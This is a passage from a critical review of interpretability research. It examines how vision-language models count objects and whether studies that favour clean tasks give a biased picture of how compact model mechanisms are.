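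Che and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time and called a head important if patching it changed the logit difference by more than 0.05. Of the model's 784 heads, 43 met this threshold. To interpret the heads, they developed *HeadLens*, which takes the vector that one head adds to the residual stream, translates it into the form used by the last layer, and lists the ten tokens it most strongly promotes. They describe four types of head.

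| Type | Location | What the heads do, according to Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Mostly layer 1 | Attend to objects and extract colour and shape |
| Cross-modal routing | Mostly layers 18 to 24 | Attend to the image and turn what they find into number information |
| Counting aggregation | Late layers | Attend mostly to text and combine number information from earlier layers |
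| Awareness | One head each in layers 23 and 26 | Register whether any object is present, or how hard the counting is |

The evidence for these types of head is uneven. The 20 most important heads that Che and colleagues list are all in layers 16 to 26, so they include no visual grounding heads from layer 1. Those heads are identified by where they attend and which tokens HeadLens gives for them. The difficulty head is among the 20, but its label comes from decoded words such as "unnecessary" for one dot and "difficult" for many. Nobody has shown that later parts of the model use this difficulty information.

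The evidence for the counting aggregation heads is stronger. Three neighbouring heads in layer 26 rank highest and account for 44% of the total importance of all 20 heads. For one of them, HeadLens ranks the correct number first in 77% of pictures. But the term "aggregation" may overstate their role. The count has already reached the last token by layer 26, so these heads may only turn a finished total into the right word. If so, they resemble the name movers in the IOI circuit, which write out a name that other heads have selected.

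### Running totals inside the image

Hasani and colleagues studied an earlier stage, in which the total forms. Their tool, *CountScope*, inserts the activation of one item into a very simple prompt that contains a placeholder and a counting question. If the activation of the third apple in a list makes the model answer "3", that activation contains a running count.

In lists that repeated a single word, the items carried such counts clearly. Even the ninth item gave the answer "9" a probability of 0.84. In drawn scenes with up to five identical shapes, the number matching a shape's place in the sequence received an average probability of 0.59. The sequence mostly ran left to right and top to bottom, the order in which the language decoder receives the visual tokens.

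Hasani and colleagues also tested whether the model continues from these running counts. Suppose one picture has five shapes and another has four. They would copy the activations of the last two shapes in the first picture onto the first two in the second. A model that continued from the copied total would count the two remaining shapes as the sixth and seventh and answer "7":

5 + 4 − 2 = 7

For Qwen2.5-VL, the average effect was about 0.4 for pictures and 0.9 for lists of words that followed the question, on a scale where 1 would mean a complete switch to the predicted answer. The model therefore seems to keep a running count in both cases, though less reliably for pictures.

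Larger counts took more layers to form. The number 1 was readable from about layer 5, and 9 only from about layer 16. Hasani and colleagues suggest that a model's depth therefore limits how high it can count. When they drew lines dividing each picture into four regions, accuracy on pictures of 10 to 20 objects rose from 10.0% to 50.4%, even though the model still had to answer with only the total. Asking for written reasoning without the lines raised accuracy only to 15.3%.

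Both studies used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their results fit together well. The running counts have mostly formed by layer 16, about where Che and colleagues see the count begin to leave the image. If the heads they rank highest are in the later part of this process, most of those heads move and write the total, while much of the counting happens earlier.

Hasani and colleagues also applied CountScope to photographs from COCO. The correct position received an average probability of 0.38, compared with 0.15 for each of the other numbers. The running count also fell behind, with 3 the most likely number for the fourth object and 4 for the fifth. This is reasonable evidence that the mechanism also operates on photographs, but it is less accurate there than the results on drawn scenes would suggest.

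Part of the count was in the background patches. In the largest drawn scenes, these patches gave the correct total a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for patches containing objects. This matches what Cui and colleagues found for position.

### The probing objection

Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, attribute counting errors to the output layer, which turns the last activation into logits. They placed one to nine identical shapes on a nine-by-nine grid with a black background, and trained a linear probe on each layer to identify the number of shapes. In LLaVA-OneVision, a probe on the final token at the last layer was almost always right, while the model's own answers were about 30 percentage points less accurate. Results were similar for the other models of this design.

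Che and colleagues object that a probe can succeed trivially on such simple pictures. They say it could exceed 99% accuracy even before the VLM has processed the image. A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an image has 100 visual tokens, and that along some direction a token has the value 1 if it covers a dot and 0 otherwise. The average over the image is then:

average = number of dots / 100

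Averaged over the image, seven dots give 0.07 and eight give 0.08, so a linear probe can recover the number by multiplying by 100. The model has registered where the dots are but has not counted them, since the averaging does the adding. A probe on the final token could succeed for the same reason, because an attention head that attends evenly to the whole image computes this average.

Alghisi and colleagues' own results support the objection. A probe could solve the task from the image encoder's output, before the decoder had done anything. The probe's success at the last layer therefore does not show that the decoder counted correctly and the output layer then introduced the error. Pang and colleagues also found that the number was readable far beyond the range in which their small model could name it.

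A stronger test is to retrain only the output layer and see whether the errors disappear. Alghisi and colleagues did this using shapes or colours that did not appear in the test data. Average accuracy across five VLMs rose by 17.13 percentage points, to 78.13%, so the output layer evidently causes some errors. But LLaVA-OneVision reached only 81.10%, well below its probe's accuracy.

The probe may have had an easier test than the retrained layer. The test set uses the same 729 arrangements for each of 24 kinds of object. Unless the researchers kept all copies of an arrangement in the same split, the probe could have been tested on arrangements from its training data that differed only in colour or shape. Retraining the output layer on photographs raised accuracy on photographs by only 4.46 points.

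Che and colleagues' own probe had low accuracy in the early layers, then improved steeply between layers 15 and 23. The low early accuracy need not contradict their objection, because it probably comes from averaging only the tokens that covered objects. In the example above, that average is 1 for any number of dots. Their probe is therefore a more demanding test, since it can work only if the model has encoded the count in the object tokens. But the count became readable there at the same layers where replacing the visual tokens stopped changing the answer, so the model may no longer use it by then.

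Che and colleagues also apply their objection to CountScope, where it is much weaker. CountScope does not train a classifier on the activations. The model has to produce the number itself, so information that only a specially trained probe could extract would not help it.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* reports another way to answer the objection. For each picture, the researchers took a probe's direction for the correct number, subtracted its direction for the number the model had given, and added a multiple of the result to the model's activation. This raised accuracy on drawn scenes over a range of multiples, while random directions lowered it. The directions therefore affect the model's answers. But the researchers had to know the correct number to choose the direction, so the experiment does not show that the model already represented it.

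Their error detector is better evidence on that point because, once trained, it needs only the activations. Asking the model again whenever the detector predicted a mistake raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. The activations evidently contain signs that an answer is wrong, but this doesn't show that they contain the correct count.

Counting errors may have no single cause. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) attributes wrong counts to several faults, including imprecise pointing, losing track and failing to check the answer. Simple tools let one VLM count fifty dots exactly but left most others no better or worse, as one would expect if different models fail at different steps.

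### Ten shared heads

Che and colleagues' main evidence that counting stands for wider visual reasoning is the overlap between the heads used for different tasks. For each task, they replaced each head's output with its average over a dataset and selected the 20 heads whose replacement did the most damage. The tasks covered counting in drawn and real pictures, colour and shape, spatial relations in CLEVR's computer-generated scenes, general questions about images, and mathematical questions from the MathVista benchmark.

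They report that counting shares more than 33% of its critical heads with the tasks that require reasoning. This figure is a Jaccard index, so at least 10 of the 20 heads on each list are the same. Two random sets of 20 from 784 heads would share about half a head on average (20 × 20 / 784 = 0.51), so chance cannot explain the overlap. Colour shares few heads with any other task.

Random sets are a weak comparison, though, because some heads near the end of the model might help produce the answer to almost any question. Those heads would then appear on most lists, whatever reasoning came before. The three most important counting heads are obvious candidates because they are in layer 26 of 28.

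The colour result is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Colour questions also need answers, so heads that write every kind of answer should appear on the colour list too. Colour information must also move from the image to the last token, which suggests that many of the routing heads are not general-purpose either.

But the shared heads might specialise in writing numbers. Many of MathVista's questions have numerical answers, as do CLEVR's counting questions, but colour questions never do. Counting and mathematics could therefore share heads that turn a quantity into a digit, while colour doesn't use them, even if the model works out the quantity in a completely different way for each task.

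The researchers could test this with a simple control, showing the model a printed digit and asking which digit it is. The answer would be a number, but the model would not have to count. If this task shared as many heads with MathVista as counting does, the overlap would be weak evidence about reasoning. If it shared far fewer, Che and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger.

The low overlap for colour also needs checking, because it could reflect either a separate mechanism or a noisy ranking. Naming the colour of a single shape is easy, and if no head matters much, the ranking of the top 20 may depend on very small differences. Repeating the search with new colour pictures would show how stable the list is.

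Predicting which questions the model will get wrong without the ten shared heads, then removing them to check, would give better evidence than any overlap score. If the heads support visual reasoning, removing them should lower accuracy on questions about spatial relations whose answers are words, and lower it more than removing ten other heads from the same layers. Che and colleagues instead tested their idea by training the model.

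### What training on dots improves

They trained three VLMs on 8,000 pictures, half with dots and half with polygons. Their method has three parts:

- Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the attention weights in every layer so that the model gives the right number.
- An attention penalty, which pushes the model to attend to the objects in the layers where the researchers had found most of the visual grounding and routing heads.
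- Head sharpening, which makes the important routing and aggregation heads concentrate their attention on fewer tokens.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 8.36 percentage points on two other counting sets, SynReal and the real photographs of PixMo-Count. On three general benchmarks, the average gain was 1.54 points. The table shows how these gains grew as Che and colleagues added each part of the method.

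| Training | Average gain on counting | Average gain on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.59 | 1.03 |
| With the attention penalty | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| With head sharpening as well | 8.36 | 1.54 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which requires no knowledge of a circuit, gave two-thirds of the general improvement on its own. The attention penalty added 0.37 points, and head sharpening, the only part aimed at individual heads, added 0.14. The general gain is therefore weak evidence that Che and colleagues have found the right heads. But adding the penalty to one layer at a time did help at the layers they had chosen, which gives that choice some support.

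The counting gain is more convincing, but the average overstates it for photographs. Accuracy rose by 11.35 points on SynReal's 180 generated images, which is about 20 more images counted correctly. It rose by 5.36 points on the real images of PixMo-Count, and by only 1.64 points on CountBenchQA, another set of real images that the average leaves out.

Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on pictures with at most ten dots, also improved on pictures with 11 to 20 dots, from 35.00% to 48.16%. This is some evidence that it did not just memorise the training answers. But it had almost certainly seen such numbers in pictures before, so this test is easier than the one Pang and colleagues gave their small model.

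LLaVA-1.5-7B's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that counting is a foundation of visual reasoning. Training raised its accuracy on dots from 24.07% to 75.30%, by far the largest gain of the three models. But its scores on two of the general benchmarks, MMMU and RealWorldQA, rose by only 0.12 and 0.27 points. If better counting led to better visual reasoning, those scores should have risen more. The third benchmark, MathVista, rose by 2.40 points, but many of its questions involve numbers.

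To test whether any visual training would have helped, Che and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL to name the colour or shape of a single object. It learned the task almost perfectly, but its average on the general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points. They compare this drop with the gain of 1.54 points, but the gain of 1.03 points from ordinary fine-tuning on counting is a fairer comparison, because neither that gain nor the drop includes the other parts of their method. The difference is about 1.3 points, which suggests that the choice of task matters.

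The comparison between counting and colour training does not establish that counting itself made the difference. The counting pictures had up to ten objects and the colour pictures had one, so practice with several objects at once might explain why counting helped more. The colour training also used fewer pictures (4,960) and adjusted the MLPs as well as the attention weights. Researchers could test the effect of multiple objects by keeping the dots and polygons and changing only the question, for example by asking for the colour of the leftmost polygon. If that training helped as much as counting, the benefit would come from handling several objects.

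The effect is also small. In the colour experiment, scores on individual benchmarks changed by between −0.8 and +0.2 points, and Che and colleagues describe these changes as noise or slight degradation. By that standard, a gain of 1.00 on MathVista is weak evidence of better visual reasoning in general. General benchmarks also contain some counting questions, so scoring those questions separately would show whether anything else improved.

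### What a colour task can reveal

In a visual task, colour can be the property the model has to name or the cue it uses to select an object. In Che and colleagues' experiments, it was the property to name, and each training picture had only one object. Such a task can show how a visible property becomes a word, and it is a useful control for tasks with more steps, but it cannot show how a model finds the right object among several.

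The text colour task of Merullo and colleagues requires the model to select an object, and it shares most of its attention heads with IOI. Che and colleagues may therefore have found low overlap because the model had nothing to select, and a colour question about several objects could give a quite different result.

Colour can also determine which objects belong in a count, but Alghisi and colleagues found that it made little difference when all the objects were the same. Average accuracy across seven models was between 55% and 59% for circles of every colour. Shape mattered more, with average accuracy of 58% for circles and 47% for squares. A counting result from red circles should therefore hold for blue ones, but a researcher would need to test it again with squares.

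Colour mattered once the model had to use it to choose which shapes to count. When Alghisi and colleagues asked for the number of magenta circles and added red circles to the picture, average accuracy fell by 23 percentage points. Adding small red stars, which also differ from the magenta circles in shape and size, lowered it by 14 points. Che and colleagues' dot pictures do not test this selection, although many everyday counting questions require it.

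Questions such as "What colour is the object left of the cube?" would be a better test of whether counting and visual reasoning share a mechanism than either MathVista or questions about the colour of a lone shape. They require selecting an object, but their answers are not numbers. If they used many of the same heads as counting, heads that write digits could not explain the overlap.

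## Does choosing clean behaviour select clean mechanisms?

Researchers mostly choose tasks that suit their methods, which raises a statistical form of the streetlight objection. If models use simpler mechanisms for these tasks than for others, published circuits will make models look simpler than they are, even if every circuit is correct.

### The selection argument

A mechanism is *compact* here if a small set of components carries it out using one procedure that a researcher can describe. As an invented example, suppose a model has 100 behaviours, 30 of which have compact mechanisms. Researchers study only behaviours that pass certain screens, and 60% of those with compact mechanisms pass, compared with 10% of the rest.

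| Behaviours (invented) | Compact | Not compact | Share compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| The 25 that pass | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| The 75 that fail | 12 | 63 | 16% |

Someone who read all 25 published studies would think that most behaviours have compact mechanisms, when fewer than a third do.

The size of the bias depends on the ratio between the two pass rates:

odds of compact among published = odds among all × (pass rate of compact / pass rate of the rest) = (30/70) × (60/10) = 18/7

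A strict screen doesn't change the share of compact behaviours if it passes both groups at the same rate. If it passed 10% of 30 compact behaviours and 70 others, 3 compact behaviours and 7 others would remain, so the share would still be 30%. We can't calculate the true share from the published share without knowing the ratio of the compact behaviours' pass rate to the others'. If 72% of published circuits are compact, the true share is 30% with a ratio of 6, 56% with a ratio of 2, and 72% with a ratio of 1.

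Narrow prompts can cause a different mistake by making a mechanism look more compact than it is. For instance, Qwen3-VL answers localisation questions by a different pathway when a scene contains only one shape. More varied prompts for the same task would correct that mistake but not a biased choice of tasks. Correcting that bias requires looking at behaviours that researchers normally reject.

### What the usual screens favour

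Researchers usually choose tasks with a one-token answer, a template that keeps positions aligned, high model accuracy, and a circuit that reaches a faithfulness threshold. These criteria probably differ in how much they favour compact mechanisms.

Requiring a one-token answer limits researchers to tasks that a model can solve in a single pass through its layers. That rules out long procedures, though a single pass can still involve thousands of neurons. Aligned templates favour tasks that a positional rule can solve, such as copying the second name.

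Choosing tasks on which a model is highly accurate could select for either simple or complicated mechanisms. The model may be accurate because it has learned one general rule, or because it has several methods and some still work when others fail. GPT-2 small's backup name movers help it do well on IOI, and they also make the circuit larger.

Researchers usually add components to a circuit until it meets the faithfulness threshold, so almost any task will pass at some circuit size. The threshold favours tasks with compact circuits only if researchers abandon tasks whose circuits turn out too large to describe, and they rarely report how often they do this.

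### Arithmetic passes every screen

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studies a task that meets all four conditions. Its main model, Llama3-8B, represents each number from 0 to 1,000 as one token, so a prompt like "226 – 68 =" always has four tokens. The study used only prompts the model answered correctly. The circuit it found had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

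In the later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Each responded to some pattern in the numbers, rather than carrying out a step of a single method, such as subtracting the ones and then the tens. Many raised the logits of the answers that fitted their pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range.

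A made-up example shows how such rules could combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron promotes numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two both promote 158, 168 and 178. The third promotes only 158 of these, so 158 gets the highest logit, although no neuron has calculated 226 − 68.

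Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one of their predefined heuristic types. About 45% of the important neurons for one operation were not important for the others. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's behaviour early in training, so they do not seem to have replaced an earlier algorithm.

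Mueller and colleagues looked for where models represent an intermediate step that a person would use in addition, whether to carry a one. Replacing this information in "17 + 25" with its value from "30 + 47", which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. With the best method and layer, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer in 66% of such tests and Gemma-2 2B in 46%. The researchers describe Gemma's results as no better than chance. Yet circuits for the same kind of arithmetic reproduced Llama's behaviour almost perfectly.

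Arithmetic therefore shows that a clean task doesn't guarantee a single clean procedure. This is compatible with the selection argument, which is about rates. In the invented example, 7 of the 25 published behaviours lack compact mechanisms, and arithmetic could be one of them.

The arithmetic case also shows that a mechanism can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. Arithmetic is compact in the share of neurons it needs, but not in its procedure. A survey that recorded only circuit size would count it among the 18, so anyone estimating the bias has to specify which kind of compactness they mean.

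### Rule-like tasks and simplified models

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) found that simplified descriptions of a model tended to work less well on tasks that follow strict rules than on other tasks. If clean behaviour came from clean mechanisms, they should work best on the rule-bound tasks.

One study simplified the vectors that an attention head compares to decide where to attend, keeping only the few directions along which they varied most, and checked whether the model's predictions stayed the same. In a two-layer model trained to match brackets, four directions were enough for nearly 100% agreement with the original model on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original model still did almost perfectly, but the simplified one often disagreed with it.

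They repeated the test on larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the code, which both follow fairly strict rules, than for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head that behaved like an induction head reduced agreement with the original model on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

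A simple account of a rule-like behaviour can fit the familiar cases but miss details that the model needs in others. Friedman and colleagues suggest that rule-like tasks require more precise attention than predicting a space, which many nearby characters can help with.

The evidence has limits. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one head at a time, which is different from finding a circuit. There was no clear drop for Java code nested more deeply than the training examples. In the bracket model, a different simplification, which made the head attend to only one position, slightly outperformed the original on deeper nesting. The results are a reason not to trust a simple description just because the task looks simple, but they do not show how compact the underlying mechanisms are.

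The paper also compares interpretability with research on the retina. Early studies used bars and grids, but some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background. No experiment with bars and grids could have revealed what those neurons do. Experiments with drawn scenes could miss parts of a VLM in the same way.

### Grouping prompts by how the model processes them

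None of this measures the bias. Measuring it would require circuits for behaviours chosen some other way, and several recent methods drop at least one of the usual screening criteria.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, drop the assumption that all prompts for a task share a mechanism. To show why this matters, they mixed arithmetic prompts with prompts for a task called entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that used 5% of the model's edges.

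| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Almost all of its edges (98%) also appear in at least one of the two separate circuits. A researcher who didn't know about the mixture could have mistaken this circuit for a single, highly faithful mechanism. Passing the faithfulness threshold is therefore weak evidence that a single procedure produces a behaviour.

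The researchers next made 32 variants of four familiar tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of items involved. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked about as well on a second variant as the circuit found on the second variant itself. The table combines results from three models.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
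|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. IOI is the standard example of a clean task, but only 3 of its 21 pairs worked in both directions. If the screens reliably selected behaviours with one mechanism, more of its pairs should have done so. The 14 pairs that worked in one direction are ambiguous, however, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's.

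Arithmetic had no pair that failed in both directions, although its mechanism is a collection of many heuristics. If different variants draw on the same collection, a circuit containing the whole collection will work for all of them. This kind of test can detect when variants use different mechanisms, but it provides little evidence about whether each mechanism is a single procedure.

To find such differences without labels, Rai and colleagues scored every edge separately for each prompt, grouped prompts with similar scores, and looked for a circuit in each group. This could reveal divisions that nobody thought to build into a template. Wu and colleagues similarly found that agreement prompts fell into two main groups.

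The method worked well when the differences were large. When IOI and repeated-sequence prompts were mixed in GPT-2 small, every group contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed in both directions, the method mostly put the variants in different groups. The circuits from those groups clearly matched different variants in four of the seven cases. Random groups showed some division in two of the seven.

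For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The grouping method always returns groups, whether or not the model uses different mechanisms, so comparing them with a random split is essential. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves when they tested the method within a single task.

The more serious limit for the selection argument is the choice of tasks. All four were already popular and have prompts in a fixed format, and the researchers used each model only on tasks it did reasonably well. Their method can show that published tasks contain more mechanisms than people thought, but someone would have to apply it to ordinary text to learn anything about unpublished tasks.

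### Tracing a single prompt

A researcher who traces one prompt at a time needs no template. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Its *attribution graphs* show which internal features influenced the answer to a given prompt, and through which other features.

To make a graph, they first train a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using features that are rarely active and often represent one recognisable concept. Theirs has 30 million features. They run the prompt with these features in place of the MLP neurons, keep the original attention patterns, and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. They then trace the influence of each feature on later ones, remove the weak connections, and group related features by hand. Finally, they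 suppress or activate groups of features in the original model to see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The model used both paths on the same prompt, so sorting prompts into groups could not have separated them.

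In another case, no one-token template could have captured the answer. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing the planned word at the line break affected how the line ended, while the same change at any other position had no effect.

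This study is unusual in reporting how often the method helped. The researchers say it gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems.

These results don't show that a quarter of behaviours have compact mechanisms. A graph can be unhelpful because the mechanism is complicated, because the transcoder lacks the right features, or because the important step is the choice of where to attend, which these graphs treat as given. The researchers likewise say that the absence of planned words in some poems might be due to either the model or their transcoder. The prompts also weren't a random sample.

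A reader also can't detect the bias from a success rate of one in four. In the invented example, 25 of the 100 behaviours passed, and the share of compact ones rose from 30% to 72%. If a quarter of the compact behaviours and a quarter of the rest had passed, the success rate would have been the same, but the share would have stayed at 30%. To tell these cases apart, the reader would need to know what the failed prompts were like.

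Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". They present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, a claim that a hand-picked example can support. With attribution graphs, prompts no longer have to fit a template, but a prompt gets into the paper only if the people who read its graph can make sense of it.

### Tracing a picture

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used similar graphs to study Gemma-3-4B, a small open VLM. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer on a mixture of text and images. They interpreted a feature at a visual token by looking at other images that activated it and at the regions the image encoder attended to.

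In a case that contrasts with the counting studies, the researchers showed the model a picture of a hand with six fingers, and it answered that there were five. They found no feature for six objects in the graph, and the model's score for "6" was no higher than its scores for unrelated digits. Instead, features for the appearance of a hand led directly to features for the number five.

Pictures of dots cannot reveal this shortcut, because dots have no usual number. A model might count dots reasonably well and still answer from memory when the picture shows a hand, a car's wheels or a dog's legs. The circuit found using dot pictures would then be correct but would not explain those answers.

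The evidence for the shortcut is incomplete. The missing feature for "six" might reflect a gap in the transcoder rather than in the model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the image encoder did not represent the extra finger clearly, but say the decoder may have ignored it. Training a probe to distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands in the encoder's output would help decide between these two explanations. If suppressing the hand features made the model stop answering "5", that would be good evidence for the shortcut.

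Their other cases suggest that pictures activate many associations that a question about colour or shape would not reveal. A picture of Mars activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it showed neither. A picture of a sea otter activated features for sea lions, for animals with "sea" in their names, and for the Pacific coast where sea otters live. An image of a simple printed sum activated visual features for numerals and for groups of three objects, as well as features for mathematical operations.

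In one intervention, the researchers suppressed the visual features of Mars and activated those of Earth, which changed the output to match. They made such changes in a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the result is less direct than those of Lindsey and colleagues, who tested the original model.

These examples were selected even more heavily than Anthropic's. The researchers picked the pictures, and experts grouped the features by hand. To interpret a graph, they also collected 20 to 100 pictures related to the one they were tracing, which makes it easier to find the concepts they expected. They studied only one model and give no success rate. They acknowledge that the amount of manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

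Processing time is part of the reason. Computing a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on a high-end processor, but working out what activates its roughly 1,000 features took about 20 hours. A random sample of 100 pictures would take around 2,000 hours of processing before the experts began, which is slow but possible.

### Answers longer than one word

The one-token screen excludes captions, explanations and written reasoning, which make up much of what people ask VLMs to produce. In *FG-TRACER*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in LLaVA-1.5, LLaMA 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. They stopped one group of tokens from attending to another in nine neighbouring layers at a time. If the answer became much less likely, the model had needed that flow of information.

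For an answer of L tokens, the overall probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Small changes therefore add up quickly. If every token in a 125-token answer becomes 5% less likely, the whole answer becomes 99.8% less likely. To make long and short answers comparable, the researchers use the L-th root of each probability:

change = (p_blocked^(1/L) − p_normal^(1/L)) / p_normal^(1/L)

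In this example the change is −5%, whatever the length of the answer.

The formula can hide a large effect on a single token. If the number that answers a question about a chart becomes ten times less likely while the other 124 tokens stay the same, the formula gives a change of only about −1.8%. The researchers partly avoid this by also scoring the final answer separately from the reasoning.

That separate score led to their most useful result. When LLaMA 3.2-Vision or Qwen2.5-VL had already written out its reasoning about a chart, the final answer depended very little on information flowing from the image to the text, because the model had already put what it needed into words. A researcher who looked for a circuit only at the final answer would find how the model uses its written reasoning but miss how it read the chart. When the models wrote captions, by contrast, they kept taking information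 directly from the image.

Saporita and colleagues also ranked words by how much they depended on the image. In LLaMA's answers about charts, blocking the flow of information from the image to the text made "examine" 77% less likely and "the" only 7% less likely. They conclude that words for relations and procedures are strongly grounded in the picture. But "examine" doesn't describe anything in a chart. It may be more sensitive because many other words could fit in its place, so any disturbance changes the choice, whereas grammar often makes "the" the obvious next word. Comparing words that were equally likely before the intervention would show how much of the difference comes from the picture.

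The main analysis in this study includes only correct answers, which is one of the usual screens. To test this screen, the researchers repeated the analysis on wrong answers to questions about text in photographs. They found the same patterns in all three models, so for this task the screen made little difference to the general route that information took.

The measurements are too coarse to extend that conclusion to circuits. Each covers all the tokens of one kind and nine layers at once, so two quite different sets of heads could produce the same pattern. The method can be applied to behaviours that templates exclude, but it can't show whether their mechanisms are compact. The correct-answer filter also left only about 400 chart questions for LLaVA, compared with about 2,000 for each of the other models, so differences between models may partly come from differences in the questions.

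### Tasks chosen because nobody had studied them

The MIB benchmark comes closest to a direct comparison. Besides the familiar IOI and arithmetic tasks, Mueller and colleagues included two "precisely because they have not been studied". These are multiple-choice questions about colours, which state the answer in the prompt, and school science questions, which come in an easy and a challenging set. These two tasks are a better guide to what popular tasks might leave out, because they were not chosen for their tidy circuits.

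For each task, they measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The score is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so a score of 0 means circuits of every size match the model. A score of roughly 0.11 would result if faithfulness were 0 for circuits with less than 11% of the edges and 1 for all larger ones. Random circuits score about 0.7. The table gives the best score any method achieved.

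| Task | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Multiple choice, colours | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.04 | not tested |
| Science questions, challenging | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |

As the selection argument predicts, the popular tasks have more compact circuits in Llama. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because Llama answered 93% of the easy science questions correctly but only 69% of the IOI prompts. In Gemma, however, the gap nearly disappears. Colour questions score the same as IOI, and the easy science questions score only slightly worse.

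These numbers also depend on the method. Two versions of attribution patching gave 0.11 and 0.30 for Llama on the easy science questions. Researchers developed such methods partly by testing them on tasks like IOI, so the methods may suit those tasks better, in which case higher scores there would reflect the methods more than the model.

The search for intermediate steps suggests the opposite. For the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers proposed that a model first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. Interventions on that position changed Llama's answers as predicted in up to 93% of cases for the colour questions and 84% for the easy science questions. For interventions on the carry in addition, the figure reached only 66%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because guessing would succeed at different rates. Still, the less popular of these tasks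 fit a simple human description better, even though the popular one has the circuit that best matches the model.

The new tasks avoid the screen for familiarity but not the others. They have one-letter answers, a fixed format and matched counterfactual prompts, and the researchers kept only correct answers when they looked for intermediate steps. The multiple-choice format may have created the clean intermediate step they found, because a model has to pick a letter whatever the question is about, and the position of the right option does not show how the model worked out the science. The gaps in the table also come partly from a screen, since Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits and so could not be used in the arithmetic test.

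A study could measure the bias by starting from ordinary text and images instead of tasks. Researchers would pick random positions in documents and in conversations about pictures, and look for the mechanism behind the model's next prediction at each one. Before starting, they would have to define compactness, for example as the smallest share of edges that gives a faithfulness of 0.8 on similar inputs, and choose a separate test for whether the mechanism is a single procedure. They would publish every result and record which behaviours would have passed the usual screens. A hundred behaviours would be enough to detect a difference as large as the invented one, 72% against 16%, but detecting a difference between 72% and 60% would take several hundred.
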